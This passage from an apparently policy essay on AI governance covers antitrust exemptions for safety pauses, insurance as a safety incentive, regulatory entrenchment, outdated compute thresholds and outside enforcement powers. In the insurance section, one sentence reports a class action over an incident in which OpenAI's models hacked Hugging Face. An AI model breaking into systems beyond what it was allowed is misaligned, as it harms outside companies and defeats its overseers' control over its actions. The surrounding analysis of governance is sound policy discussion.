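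Felstead's proposed remedies include amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that qualifying joint research projects are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that address a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Felstead also suggests that Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

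Other remedies would not need Congress. The Justice Department could review a plan in advance and tell the companies how it would apply the law. It could also join the FTC in restoring guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the two agencies withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and may support restoring the guidelines. His support could help because he is now a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines.

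Antitrust law explains only part of the developers' behaviour. It did not stop any developer from keeping a promise to pause on its own, and it generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law that would bind them all. A broad antitrust exemption could be dangerous, because leading companies could call a pause whenever a challenger was about to overtake them. If a public agency had to approve each pause, it could allow those that dealt with a real danger and refuse those that only protected the leaders.

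### When insurers could enforce safety

Insurers have sometimes acted as safety inspectors because accidents cost them money. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover a dangerous one. An AI insurer could similarly demand better safeguards or charge a careless developer more.

This works only if developers would otherwise have to pay for the harm they cause, and courts are still deciding when they are liable. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Developers must also need the insurance, because either the law or their customers require it. Otherwise, a company with $100 billion in the bank could pay for smaller accidents itself.

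A developer may have no financial reason to adopt a worthwhile safety measure against a disaster that would cost more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a safety measure costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance. The measure would save society an average of $5 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the measure would save it an average of only $250 million a year, far less than the measure costs.

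Full insurance would fix this in principle. Making its system safer would cut the developer's fair premium from $10 billion to $5 billion and leave it $2 billion better off. But the policy would have to cover $1 trillion, which is comparable to the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, so nobody could reliably offer it. A policy that paid only $50 billion would leave the incentive as weak as before.

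The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Insurers could cover those payments, which would give them a reason to prevent the larger disaster as well. Developers could also pool their liability, as American nuclear plant operators do, which would give them a reason to watch each other.

Insurers also need a way to judge the risk. They have long records of car crashes but none of the AI disasters that researchers fear most. In late 2025, some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from ordinary business policies. Better testing could help. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, measurable failures, such as an agent damaging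 a customer's files, than for a loss of control that might happen once.

### Entrenchment and outdated rules

Opponents of binding rules often argue that such rules protect the largest companies. A $5 million audit takes 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. Large companies may also help write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House discussed frontier AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia and kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers.

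Europe's privacy law offers some evidence for this objection. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

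Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties, or by charging for audits in proportion to revenue. But an exemption based on revenue alone could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. A better test might combine company size with what the model can do, although someone would then have to evaluate small developers' models. The argument is weaker for rules that could apply only to a handful of very large companies.

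The other common objection is that laws go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. Thresholds based on computing power are especially vulnerable. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, well below California's threshold.

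Congress could let an agency set the technical details instead of writing them into law. The SEC and FINRA update detailed rules for stockbrokers in this way, and the European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new Act. But officials who can tighten a rule quickly can usually weaken it quickly too. The better compromise seems to be a law that fixes the power to inspect a model or block its release but lets the agency choose the tests, because that power should stay useful longer than any particular test.

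### Outside evidence and the power to impose a cost

A safety rule is more likely to last if somebody outside the company can both obtain evidence of a breach and penalize the company for it. Either power alone is much weaker. An auditor who finds a serious flaw but can report it only to the company's board depends on the board to act. California's attorney general can sue, but may never learn of a breach that no employee reports.

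Before anything goes wrong, an outsider can read a law or contract to see whether an inspector can examine unreleased models without the company's permission, who appoints and pays the inspector, and who receives the findings. The outsider can also estimate the net cost of a breach by comparing the largest realistic penalty with what a developer would gain from releasing a model a few months early.

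Enforcement can also hurt the enforcer, so a regulator's or industry body's first action against a large developer would be much better evidence of its willingness to enforce the rules than its formal powers are.
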